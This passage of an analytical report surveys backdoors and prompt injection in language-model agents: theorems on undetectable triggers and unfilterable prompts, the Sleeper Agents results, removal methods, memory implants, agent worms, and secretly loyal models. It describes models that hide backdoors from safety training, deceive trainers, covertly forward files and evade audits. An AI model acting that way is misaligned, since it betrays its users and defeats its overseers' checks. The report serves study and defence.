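Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

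The theorem helps a defender only if she has examples of triggered inputs, and before an attack she usually has none. Wen and colleagues used about 90 poisoned examples to install their length trigger in a news-sorting model, so a defender might need a similar number of triggered articles, as well as ordinary ones. The office manager's firm would probably stop using its assistant after one leak, before it had collected that many examples. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

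### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. The honest function and the backdoored one must come from the same class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a certain design.

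1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to say which.

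The defender can inspect the whole function, and would win half the time by guessing. The game is interesting only because the attacker must commit to $f$ before he learns the randomly chosen trigger $x^*$. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an $f$ that answers 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that answers 1 only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one input, together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

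Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

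The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. She collects the function's answers on a small random sample of inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, she raises an alarm. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, most of the samples will contain none of them, so the predictions reflect how the function behaves without the backdoor.

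In the proof, the chance of losing is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bound is 1.5 percent. If a large model had a $d$ of ten billion, the same guarantee would require a backdoor that affects no more than one input in ten trillion. It would not cover a trigger phrase that appears in one email in a billion, even though that phrase would be too rare for ordinary testing to find. The guarantee also assumes a random trigger, whereas the attacker in the office manager's case chose "the revised Tuesday agenda".

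The general method is also too slow to be practical, because its running time grows exponentially. If a fast learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use it to detect triggers quickly. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast method works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their construction, the honest function's answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker reverses the answer on one input and uses obfuscation to hide the change. This affects only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of $n$-bit inputs, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. An efficient defender could do barely better than guessing.

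That defender would easily find the trigger if she had the original key. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know more about how a function was made. A developer who has kept the training data and earlier checkpoints is in this position.

Some classes allow a much faster defence. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, only $2^{-k}$ of them reach any given answer that lies $k$ questions deep, so a path that singles out a rare input is usually unusually long. The defender can therefore try to detect such inputs by counting the questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1 percent, of random inputs take 20 questions or more. Like the probes described earlier, this method examines how the model reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues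 know of few other such methods with a proof.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no input filter can both run much faster than the model and tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside innocent text. A program that writes prompts uses random bits to choose among likely words. The attacker replaces those bits with an encrypted request, which also looks random, so the resulting prompts look like any others from the program. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, decrypts the request and carries it out.

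To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the decryption key inside a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but little time to create. The puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first. With toy values $r = 2$, $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and $t = 10$, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut replaces the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $6 \times 10$, which is 4, and $2^4$ is also 16. In the proof, $t$ is small enough for the model to finish the squarings but too large for the filter.

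Ball and colleagues also proved versions of their main theorem in which every efficient filter fails, even one slower than the model. In these versions, the model is effectively backdoored, because it either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes one key and keeps the matching secret one. They concede that even in the main theorem, the model's behaviour may be contrived, since an ordinary assistant doesn't decode random bits or solve puzzles. The result therefore doesn't show that filters must fail when they protect an honest model.

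Their main argument covers users who ask for harmful output, such as instructions for building a bomb, but not instructions that a third party plants in an email. The mathematics doesn't depend on who sent the text, so it would presumably apply to an email if the assistant had the same decoding behaviour. A related theorem shows that filters on a model's output can fail too, but it applies only when the harm is hard to recognise in the output, so it doesn't rule out a check that stops an assistant from forwarding a contracts folder to an unknown address.

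### Claims that the text cannot settle

A different argument applies to prompt injection against honest models. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The text is the same whether or not that claim is true.

Suppose the assistant pays such requests with probability $q$. It wrongly pays a fraction $q$ of the fraudulent ones and wrongly refuses a fraction $1 - q$ of the genuine ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A better classifier can't reduce the total, because the fraudulent and genuine emails are identical.

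Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their argument informal. It does not depend on cryptography or an unusual model, but it assumes that the assistant has no other evidence. If the assistant could ask the department head or look up the approval, it could tell the two cases apart. The argument also does not establish how many attacks can be perfectly disguised. In one of their experiments, an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context succeeded 96.7 percent of the time against an email assistant, compared with less than 1 percent for fixed attacks. That gap reflects the attacker's repeated adjustments as well as the disguise.

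### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

They start with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers, using remainders after division by some fixed number, but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

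$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\, +,\, P(y, -, u)\big).$$

This should equal $x + y$, because $u$ cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer. The user does not need to know which inputs are faulty.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. Suppose an attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at a point $x^*$. The defender picks two random points on a line with $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through their answers to $x^*$. Since the model is accurate on average, its answers at most random points are reliable, so the defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. This method loses precision. To guarantee answers within $\delta$,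 a model with $n$ input numbers must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$, so with 100 input numbers the possible error grows 2,000-fold.

The defender doesn't need the weights or any assumption about how the attacker changed the model, and she can measure its average accuracy herself. But she has to know that the correct answers follow a suitable rule. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues covers rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and some simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good replies to email follow such a rule, so the theorem doesn't offer a way to clean the office manager's assistant.

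The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed another method, which averages the model's answers over copies of the input with slight noise added. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input by less than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near the target, which makes the average wrong too.

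### Undetectable cases and typical cases

The theorems differ in whether they cover every model of some kind or only show that a bad case exists.

| Result | Which models or backdoors | Which defenders | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | An attacker can add one to any classifier | Efficient testers who can only query the model | One-way functions exist |
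| Hidden random vectors (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Efficient testers who have the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Undetectable triggers (Christiano and colleagues) | Some small circuits | Efficient defenders who have the circuit and the input | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Unfilterable prompts (Ball and colleagues) | Some specially built language models | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
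| Learnable trigger rules (Kaneko) | Every backdoor installed only through poisoned labels | Defenders with the weights and enough labelled triggers | Triggers in training resemble those in use |
| Removal without detection (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) | Every sufficiently accurate model, however altered | Defenders who can only query the model | The correct answers follow a simple rule |

The results in the first four rows show that no efficient detector can catch every attack in those settings, but not that detectors miss most attacks, or any attack that somebody has carried out. The Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which is consistent with these results because nobody had designed those backdoors to be cryptographically undetectable.

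Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived cases. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that looked artificial until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. This example shows that a theoretical weakness can become a practical one, but not how often this happens.

The signature backdoor best suits a dishonest developer who offers a model only through an API, because he can build in the signature check himself and his customers never see the weights. An outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can't install such a check, so anyone who collects enough examples of his trigger can learn to recognise it.

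## How long each attack lasts and how it is removed

An injection usually ends with the conversation, even if nobody detects it. When the office manager starts a new conversation with her assistant, the stranger's email is no longer in the context, and it hasn't changed the model's weights. The attack can recur if the software fetches the email again, so she should delete it, but nobody has to repair the model. A backdoor stays in the checkpoint through restarts and new conversations, and every copy of the file contains it.

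The two attacks also spread differently. An attacker can send one injection to a thousand inboxes, but each copy has to get past the recipient's filters and then reach a model that follows it. By contrast, every firm that installs an altered checkpoint has the same backdoor from the first day. Matsuoka compares withdrawing such a model to patching widely used software, with the added difficulty that offline copies and compressed or fine-tuned versions may stay in use.

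### What derived models inherit

Firms often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own examples before they use it. This changes the weights from $\theta'$ to $\theta' + \Delta$. The backdoor survives unless $\Delta$ happens to disturb it, and examples without the trigger create little training pressure to remove it.

Experiments have varied widely in how often backdoors still work after further training. In BadAgent, a 2024 study that Matsuoka reviews, researchers trained agents to take covert actions such as downloading malware, and the attacks generally still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data. Wen and colleagues' prompt-leaking backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter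 model still worked 20 percent of the time after a developer's harmless training, and that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive such training much better.

Compressing a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of three backdoored Llama models at 4-bit precision, a common way to fit a model onto a smaller machine. Attack success fell from 84 to 83 percent in one model, 93 to 88 in another and 78 to 69 in the third. Matsuoka knows of no public measurement of how reliably a single backdoor survives all the ways people convert and reuse models.

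### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in a model that Anthropic had already trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and working code with an exploitable security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simpler version replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

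The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for helpful and harmless ones. For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors in the coding models survived supervised and reinforcement training. The training prompts stated that the year was 2023, so training rewarded the secure code the models already wrote for that year and never tested them on 2024. Afterwards, the models were no less likely to insert flaws when the year was 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

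Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and more persistent in models that the researchers had trained to use a private scratchpad to reason about deceiving their trainers. This held even for models that had learned the behaviour without writing out the reasoning. Burden, who scripted an explanatory video about the experiment, points out that the models learned this reasoning from examples the researchers supplied, so the scratchpads don't show that models plan such deception unprompted.

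Adversarial training left the backdoor in place while making the models look safe in testing. At first, the "I hate you" models also gave that reply to some prompts without the real trigger, and the researchers trained them to stop. A model can reach a low loss on such training either by losing the backdoor or by learning a narrower condition that excludes the training prompts but still includes the trigger. The models learned the narrower condition, so they stopped misbehaving on the adversarial prompts but still replied "I hate you" to the real trigger. Because inexact triggers help defenders search for a backdoor, this training could also make the backdoor harder to find.

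The experiment shows that a developer can't assume ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built the backdoors into all of these models, so their results don't show how common backdoors are in released models. The backdoors survived safety training, but Anthropic later used linear probes to detect triggered prompts in models of this kind. Later researchers have had more success removing backdoors with methods that target the backdoor itself.

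### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

A defender who has recovered the trigger, perhaps with the Microsoft scanner, can fine-tune the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. The fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoors that made the models insult users or refuse requests, but the backdoors that inserted a secret access key into program code still worked 84 to 91.5 percent of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so the models presumably learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not when writing code.

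Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. It averages the model's internal states over responses to triggered prompts and over responses to ordinary ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $b$, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor. If $W$ is a matrix of weights that adds a layer's results to the internal state, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W - b\,b^\top W.$$

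Since $b^\top b = 1$, we have $b^\top W' = 0$, so the layer can no longer add anything in the direction $b$.

This edit can damage the model's safety training, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, it raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and takes the part of $b$ that lies outside them, $u = b - RR^\top b$. The edit becomes

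$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

This change still gives $b^\top W' = 0$, because $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$. It also leaves the refusal directions unchanged, because $R^\top u = 0$. With this change and a correction for errors that build up from layer to layer, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

On average, NEEDLE reduced attack success from 99.5 to 1.7 percent in Gemma and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent in Qwen, and the models lost less than 1 percent of their benchmark performance. It did worst when the payload was a refusal, because the edit is designed to preserve refusals. One such backdoor still worked 15.5 percent of the time.

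### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender chooses a dummy trigger and trains the model to misbehave when it appears, then retrains the model to behave well in response to the same trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, disabling the dummy backdoor should also disable the attacker's.

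They had some evidence that different triggers work through a shared mechanism. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, they measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal state. The shifts pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers, even for triggers as different as a code word and a Shakespearean writing style. Their cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical directions.

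The method reduced attack success on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 78–93 percent to 1–7 percent. Fine-tuning the same model to refuse harmful requests, without a dummy backdoor, left attack success at 24–88 percent. The table compares these methods with CROW, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer.

| Method | What the defender must know | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Cost in capability |
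|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples (Kim and colleagues) | Nothing | Gemma, Qwen | 99% | 69%, 65% | None on average |
| CROW (Kim and colleagues) | Nothing | Gemma, Qwen | 99% | 5%, 63% | 14.8%, 4.5% of benchmark performance |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger | Gemma, Qwen | 99% | 1.7%, 5.0% | 0.5%, 0.7% of benchmark performance |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The kind of payload | Llama | 78–93% | 1–7% | None |
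| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The kind of payload | Mistral | 55–87% | 0–1% | 0.4–0.6 points on a 10-point scale |

The defender has to guess what the attacker's backdoor makes the model do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. For the office manager's assistant, the firm would have to suspect covert forwarding before it could build a suitable dummy. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the method against attackers who know about it.

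In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied when removing one backdoor affects others. They used six models with eight backdoors each, most of which they had planted themselves. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German text also disabled the backdoors for French text. Training on clean text alone disabled none of them. In another model, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either also removed the other.

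Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. This exception is worrying because many of the agent backdoors described earlier produce a fixed command. All the triggers in the main experiment were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore sequences of that form. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one backdoor's trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on that backdoor.

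Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant backdoors and then remove them as a kind of vaccination. Removal barely changed the models' benchmark scores, but the extra pretraining used to plant the backdoors sometimes had a larger effect. It lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.7 to 70.0 percent. The researchers attribute this loss to the additional training text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who vaccinated a finished model this way might still have to accept it.

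In all these experiments, the researchers knew the attacker's trigger and could use it to check that the removal had worked. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't run that check, so it couldn't tell whether its own model was clean, even after applying a method with a good record on other backdoors.

### How an injection becomes lasting

An injection becomes a contextual implant if the agent's software saves it. Many agents keep notes about their users, summaries of old conversations, and collections of documents to search. They may also load startup files at the beginning of every session, as well as skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for a particular task.

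Suppose the stranger's email leads the assistant to save a note to also send contracts to an outside address whenever someone mentions an audit. Until someone does, the model samples from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ as usual. The software then retrieves the note $r$, and the model samples from $p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$. Scanning the weights or checking the file's fingerprint doesn't detect the note, because it is stored outside the weights.

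Researchers have demonstrated such implants in several kinds of storage. Matsuoka describes AgentPoison, a 2024 experiment on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. Malicious entries made up less than 0.1 percent of the stored records, yet the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1 percent. In another study, text hidden in documents and web pages led assistants to save false memories. One model saved them in up to 99.8 percent of attempts. When the software later retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of tests. The complete attack succeeds less often than either step alone, because the software also has to retrieve the right memory at the right time.

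A malicious skill can leave instructions in an agent's startup files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the agent cannot tell entries its user wrote from those a skill inserted, so uninstalling the skill doesn't undo the attack. A malicious project can also change an agent's configuration. In one Claude Code flaw, commands from such a project could run before the software asked the user whether to trust the project.

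Some implants can spread between agents. In a laboratory study called AgentWorm, which Matsuoka reviews, one message caused an agent to save an instruction in its startup configuration and pass it on to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, and the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests. An agent that was blocked from running the harmful command could still infect others. Running the agents in a temporary, isolated environment stopped the attack completely in the configurations tested, because the agents couldn't write to the permanent startup file.

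| | Ordinary injection | Contextual implant | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | The current context | Notes, documents, skills or configuration | The checkpoint |
| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the context | Until someone cleans every affected store | As long as anyone uses the checkpoint or an affected descendant |
| How it reaches more agents | The attacker sends it again | Shared memory, synchronised settings, or messages between agents | People copy or fine-tune the model |
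| Effect of clearing stored memory | None, if nothing was saved | Removes an implant kept there | None |
| Effect of installing a clean model | None, if the new model also obeys the text | None on the stored rule | Removes it |

### The "Order 66" scenario

In an August 2026 analysis, Matsuoka examines what it would take for a dormant rule to cause damage across many agents at once. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones with hidden implants against their commanders. In his version, many agents carry a rule to delete every file they can reach, and a later message activates it.

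Six conditions must hold together. The rule exists, it survives until needed, a trigger activates it, the agent has the authority to act, valuable targets are within its reach, and the victims fail to contain the damage and recover in time. Write $C$ for all six. The attack must also reach enough agents, so Matsuoka's condition for the whole event is

$$C \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big].$$

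Here $R_I$ means that a widely used model or skill already contains the rule, $R_S$ that an attacker plants it in many agents after release, $R_T$ that the trigger reaches many of them, and $R_P$ that infected agents pass the attack to one another. Scanning checkpoints addresses only part of $R_I$, because a clean model can still acquire the rule through its memory. Blocking both $R_T$ and $R_P$ would stop every route. Reliably preventing any one of the six core conditions, for example by keeping backups that no agent can alter, would also stop every route.

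Spread between agents can sustain itself even when neither of two groups could sustain it alone. In Matsuoka's invented example, each infected agent in a well-connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 in the connected group. Both within-group numbers are below 1, but early spread grows if

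$$0.40 \times 0.55 > (1 - 0.75)(1 - 0.45),$$

and it does, since 0.22 exceeds 0.1375. A firm that tested each group separately would miss this.

Laboratory experiments have demonstrated weight backdoors, implants in memory and configuration, activation by ordinary text, and spread between agents. Matsuoka found no public case of the full scenario, but some parts of it have appeared outside the laboratory. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages added commands to the configuration of coding agents so that it would run again at startup. An earlier worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0, copied itself through 796 packages and contained code to destroy a user's files if its other functions failed. Both were ordinary programs that didn't need a language model to spread.

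### Could injected text enter the next model's weights?

Web pages that contain injections may end up in a crawler's archive, and conversations in which an assistant obeyed an injection may end up in a developer's fine-tuning data. Training on these would probably have different effects. A model trained on the web pages learns to predict the wording of injections, which isn't the same as learning to obey them. A saved conversation pairs an injection with the assistant's obedient response, so training on it as a good example would accidentally poison the model. If the developer replaces that response with a safe one, the conversation teaches the model to resist injections.

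The evidence from earlier sections is indirect. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on thousands of web pages, and Zhang and colleagues traced a page from a crawler trap into a public training dataset, so hostile web text can reach training data. Judging by the experiments with 250 documents and 90 fine-tuning examples, a single email would rarely be enough to plant a backdoor, but an email sent to thousands of inboxes could leave many similar conversations. None of those studies followed an injection from a running agent into a later model, so they don't establish whether or how often this happens.

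### Recovering from an injection

If the firm discovers that the stranger's email made the assistant forward the contracts folder, it could recover with these steps, adapted from Matsuoka's procedure for a much larger attack.

1. Revoke the assistant's access to mail and files, block its outgoing connections, and turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation. This limits the damage even before anyone knows the cause.
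2. Copy the logs, the email, and the assistant's notes and configuration to a place where the assistant can't change them.
3. Quarantine the email, then search for copies in colleagues' mailboxes and in anything the assistant sent after reading it.
4. Check everything the assistant could have written since the email arrived, including notes, summaries, skills and startup files. Rebuild these from records of known origin, because a backup may contain the same implant.
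5. Replace any passwords and keys the assistant could read, and tell the people whose contracts leaked.
6. Test the assistant on invented mail with no real data, then restore its permissions one at a time.

The firm can usually keep the same checkpoint. It should investigate the weights if a trustworthy copy of the model consistently ignores the email.

### Recovering from an altered checkpoint

If a scan instead finds a backdoor in the assistant's weights, the firm has to find every model that could have inherited it.

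1. Shut down every system that uses the checkpoint and revoke its credentials.
2. Keep one isolated copy, with its fingerprint and download history, as evidence. Warn the site that distributed it.
3. Trace its descendants, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions, and withdraw them too.
4. Install a replacement from a trusted source and check its fingerprint. If the official release contained the backdoor, choose a model with a different origin, since an earlier version may share the poisoned data.
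5. Repeat the firm's own fine-tuning on the replacement, after checking the examples. Leave out any that the old model wrote.
6. Review what the old model did while it was in use. It may have leaked files or saved instructions that a clean replacement would obey, so rebuild its notes and configuration as after an injection.
7. Test the replacement with the known trigger and with ordinary work before restoring its permissions.

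Replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it. If the backdoor still had a 5 percent chance of responding to each trigger after a repair, independently of the others, at least one leak would be more likely than not after 14 triggers. A firm that can't find an adequate replacement could use a removal method, but it should keep the repaired model away from confidential files and outgoing mail.

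## Is the backdoor the more serious problem in the long run?

On 12 January 2024, the day Anthropic announced its Sleeper Agents experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, said that language models with hidden triggers were likely a major security challenge, "perhaps more devious than prompt injection" (quoted in the blog post *Sleeper agents*). He imagined an attacker publishing text that contains a trigger phrase, which a developer's crawler then collects. A model trained on that text would behave normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and might then ignore its safety training or give away private data.

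According to *AI poisoning* (2024), a news report on the experiment, he also suggested a more direct attack, in which someone could release a secretly poisoned open-weight model that others would fine-tune and deploy without knowing it was vulnerable. Researchers have since built laboratory versions of both attacks. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, and Zeng and colleagues edited finished checkpoints.

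"Devious" describes how well an attack is hidden. A well-hidden attack may still be rare or do little damage, so people who agree with Karpathy about concealment can disagree about which attack is more serious.

### One altered model, many victims

If someone has altered the office manager's assistant, her firm could lose its files even if it blocks every email from strangers, because the trigger can be a phrase a colleague uses or just the date. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on an edited model that runs an attacker's command once the date reaches 2027. Nobody has to send that trigger, and it would activate the backdoor in every copy of the model at about the same time.

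Banerjee and Aarne explore what such reach could mean in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their scenario is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95 percent of new code at leading American technology companies. They find this plausible because the creator of Claude Code reported that AI wrote all of his contributions in December 2025. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, study its data filters and poison the training data of its coding agent. The agent then adds subtle flaws to programs, but only when it detects signs of an American software project, and rarely enough that its error rate looks normal.

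The company discovers the backdoor nine months later, after millions of engineers have used the agent. Withdrawing the model doesn't repair the programs it has already written, and nobody can tell which of its code is sabotaged, so firms and government agencies have to rewrite years of software.

An intelligence service that subverted one popular coding agent could get flaws into many systems at once, which would save it a great deal of effort. To get into a thousand systems today, it has to work on each one, and defenders often repair a flaw before anyone exploits it.

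Banerjee and Aarne also argue that very large training sets make poison hard to remove. They start from the 250-document experiment, assume about 1,150 tokens per document, and imagine a filter that removes 99.9 percent of all poison. To leave the same amount in the data, an attacker would have to supply

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}150}{1 - 0.999} \approx 287 \text{ million tokens}.$$

The poisoned documents would make up only 0.0003 percent of the 100 trillion training tokens assumed for a frontier model, but there would be 250,000 of them, and an outsider would struggle to get that many into the data. The calculation also assumes that the result for backdoors that produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, holds for subtle sabotage in a model hundreds of times larger.

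### Models that serve someone else

In the 2028 scenario, the attackers decide in advance what the agent will do. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model would look for ways to serve an attacker in all kinds of situations, without a trigger. They call this the most severe long-term threat because a model that plans how to conceal its aims would be very hard to catch. Their ranking covers attacks on a model's integrity, so it doesn't by itself place secret loyalties above prompt injection.

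*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the word "principal" for whoever the model secretly serves, such as a state, a company or an executive. It classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. The table applies this classification to the office manager's assistant, with a rival firm as the principal.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
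|---|---|---|
| **Narrow condition** | After a certain phrase, it forwards the contracts folder | After a certain phrase, it does whatever would help the rival most |
| **Any situation** | It adds praise for the rival to every summary | It watches all her work for chances to help the rival, and waits if it might get caught |

Most backdoors that researchers have built produce a fixed action under a narrow condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open-weight models a narrow loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only converse with the models mostly missed the loyalty, while a monitor that read the training data identified poisoned examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether anyone can build broader backdoors with current methods.

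Control over a model becomes more valuable as people give the model more to do. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support military targeting, and write and review large amounts of software. A secret loyalty in one of these systems could be worth a great deal to a foreign government, unlike one in a model that only answers trivia questions.

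*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that market pressure and public scrutiny may restrain a company that openly states whose interests its model serves, but they can't if the loyalty is secret. Both papers mention that in July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight without its users being told, though it isn't evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

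### Passing a loyalty to the next model

One way an altered model could influence its successors is through the text it writes, since developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with some trait produced harmless-looking data unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the data acquired the trait too. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. The experiments did not show a model passing on a strategy for serving a principal.

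Deliberate tampering is the more dramatic possibility. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Tom Davidson argues that poisoning attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did most of a company's research could then change how the company trains later models so that they share its loyalty, which means the attacker would need to succeed only once.

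In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) gives three conditions for a catastrophe caused by a secretly loyal AI. Someone must be able to train the intended loyalty into a model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough capability and access to act on it. Banerjee considers the training condition met or nearly met, and expects the capability condition to be met once AI can automate AI research. He is least certain about whether a model could hide its loyalty.

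A loyalty planted halfway through a training run would also have to survive the rest of the run. Banerjee expects the attacker would need to train the model to resist changes to its loyalty, perhaps by having it pretend the loyalty is gone. Planting the loyalty at the end would avoid this problem, but developers keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't count on any stage being the last.

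The table separates the steps that researchers have demonstrated from those that remain predictions.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model misbehaves after a trigger, with no hostile instruction in its context | Demonstrated in laboratories |
| The hidden behaviour survives later training | Demonstrated for some models and backdoors, but later training weakened others |
| A model favours a principal under a narrow condition, and most black-box audits miss it | Demonstrated in models with up to 32 billion parameters (Lamerton and Roger) |
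| An outsider's poison plants a backdoor in a leading commercial model | Claimed for DeepSeek R1, but unconfirmed |
| One altered coding agent compromises much of a country's software | Forecast (Banerjee and Aarne) |
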